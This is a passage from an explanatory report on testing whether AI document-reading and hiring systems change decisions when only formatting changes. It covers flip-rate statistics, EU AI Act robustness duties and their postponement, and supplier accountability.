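Suppose a firm tests a model on 200 documents. The output changes for 14 of them when the font changes and for 6 when the same image is run again, so the flip rates are 7% and 3%. Three documents are in both groups, which leaves 11 that changed only with the font and 3 that changed only with the repeat. If the font had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The firm has reason to suspect the font, but it needs a larger sample to be confident.

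A test with no flips doesn't prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no flips in 200 documents is (1 − q)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

If a firm tests 200 documents and no decision changes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of changed decisions is about 1.5%, so up to about 150 decisions in 10,000 could still change. One changed decision in the 200 would raise the bound to about 2.4%. To lower it to 0.1%, the firm would need to test about 3,000 documents without a changed decision.

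The bound assumes that the documents are independent. If the 200 invoices come from 20 suppliers, and all the invoices from one supplier give the same result, the test contains only 20 independent cases and the bound is about 14%.

The firm can base the threshold on costs. When two renderings lead to different decisions and only one can be right, at least one decision is wrong, so a flip rate of q means the average error rate over the two renderings is at least q/2. If checking a decision by hand costs €2 and a wrong decision costs €200, checking every decision saves money once more than 1% are wrong, provided the clerk catches the errors. A flip rate above 2% is then enough to justify checking every decision or fixing the system, but a lower rate doesn't show that errors are rare.

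This reasoning doesn't work for ranking equally good candidates, because no order is wrong. An employer could instead require that changing the font alters the shortlist no more often than rerunning the system on the same input does.

### Accuracy and robustness under the EU AI Act

In the EU, this kind of testing will become part of a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The systems should also be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and protected against attacks, including adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail).

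If a decision changes because of an ordinary font, that is probably a robustness problem under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, while a calculated pixel pattern or a hidden instruction is a cybersecurity problem. The article sets no maximum error rate or flip rate. A provider could therefore report accuracy on clean pages without showing how the system handles faint scans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests keeping records of accuracy, error rates and limits, together with reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A style-invariance test would count as one of these tests.

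Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. They include evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, as well as recruitment and selection, which the law firm Lewis Silkin describes in *AI recruitment* as part of a broad employment category. The earlier example of credit for a company with a parent guarantee would probably fall outside the list because the customer isn't a natural person. Approving supplier invoices and recommending sofas aren't on the list either.

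Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a listed system isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Providers assess this themselves and must document their reasons. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so software that scores applicants from their CVs is unlikely to qualify.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late standards and guidance and the late appointment of national authorities.

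Systems already on the market by the start date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model unchanged. A CV-screening product launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying VLM counts as a significant change, although a new model can alter how the system reads every document.

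### Plant and machinery

The legal duties for AI in industrial equipment depend largely on whether the AI is a safety component. The EUR-Lex text excludes from this category systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A VLM that files maintenance reports would normally be excluded, but one that reads a pressure gauge and decides whether a machine may keep running could qualify. Separate rules under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply by 2 August 2028, will set the AI requirements for machinery.

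In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The guidance's principles include human oversight and failsafe measures. In practice, a model that misreads 13 bar as 18 should not be able to open a valve on that reading alone.

### Several suppliers, one hiring system

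An employer's hiring system may combine one company's résumé parser, another's language model and a third's ranking software, with a cut-off score that the employer sets. Each part can pass its own test while the whole system fails. A parser might extract job titles correctly but mix up two columns of a long description. The ranking software then scores the garbled description one point lower, and the applicant is rejected for falling below the cut-off.

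Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe the same problem for discrimination. Employers bear legal responsibility for software they can't inspect, while suppliers have little view of how customers use their products. The rules they compare divide the duties differently:

| Law | Who has duties | Main weakness, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi |
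|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and the organisations that use the system | A system trained on one company's data may be biased with another's applicants |
| Colorado's AI Act | Developers and users | The information needed for an impact assessment is undefined |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers only | Suppliers can refuse to take part in audits by citing trade secrets |

In New York, only 5% of employers in one analysis had posted the required audit reports. Some of the others may not have used software the law covers, so the figure doesn't show how many broke the law. Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that suppliers update parsers and models continuously, but the law requires only one audit a year.

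An employer can test for style invariance by submitting the same résumé in two layouts and comparing the scores, without knowing how any component works. Their argument that no single party can see enough to audit the combined system, even if all of them cooperate, is therefore too pessimistic for this property. The test can show that the system is unstable but not which component is responsible, so the employer needs the suppliers' help to find the cause.

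The Omnibus strengthens the right to such help. Under the Act, a company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The amended Article 25, published on EUR-Lex, requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Suppliers of models and components for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its provider on the information and assistance they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose models. Breaches of either duty can lead to fines.

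An original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that still builds a hiring tool on that system would take on a provider's duties without the original provider's help.

For hiring systems, these duties take effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. Until then, an employer has to secure the same commitments by contract. It could ask for notice before a supplier changes a model or its image settings, a list of known failures, and permission to run test résumés through the complete system after each change.
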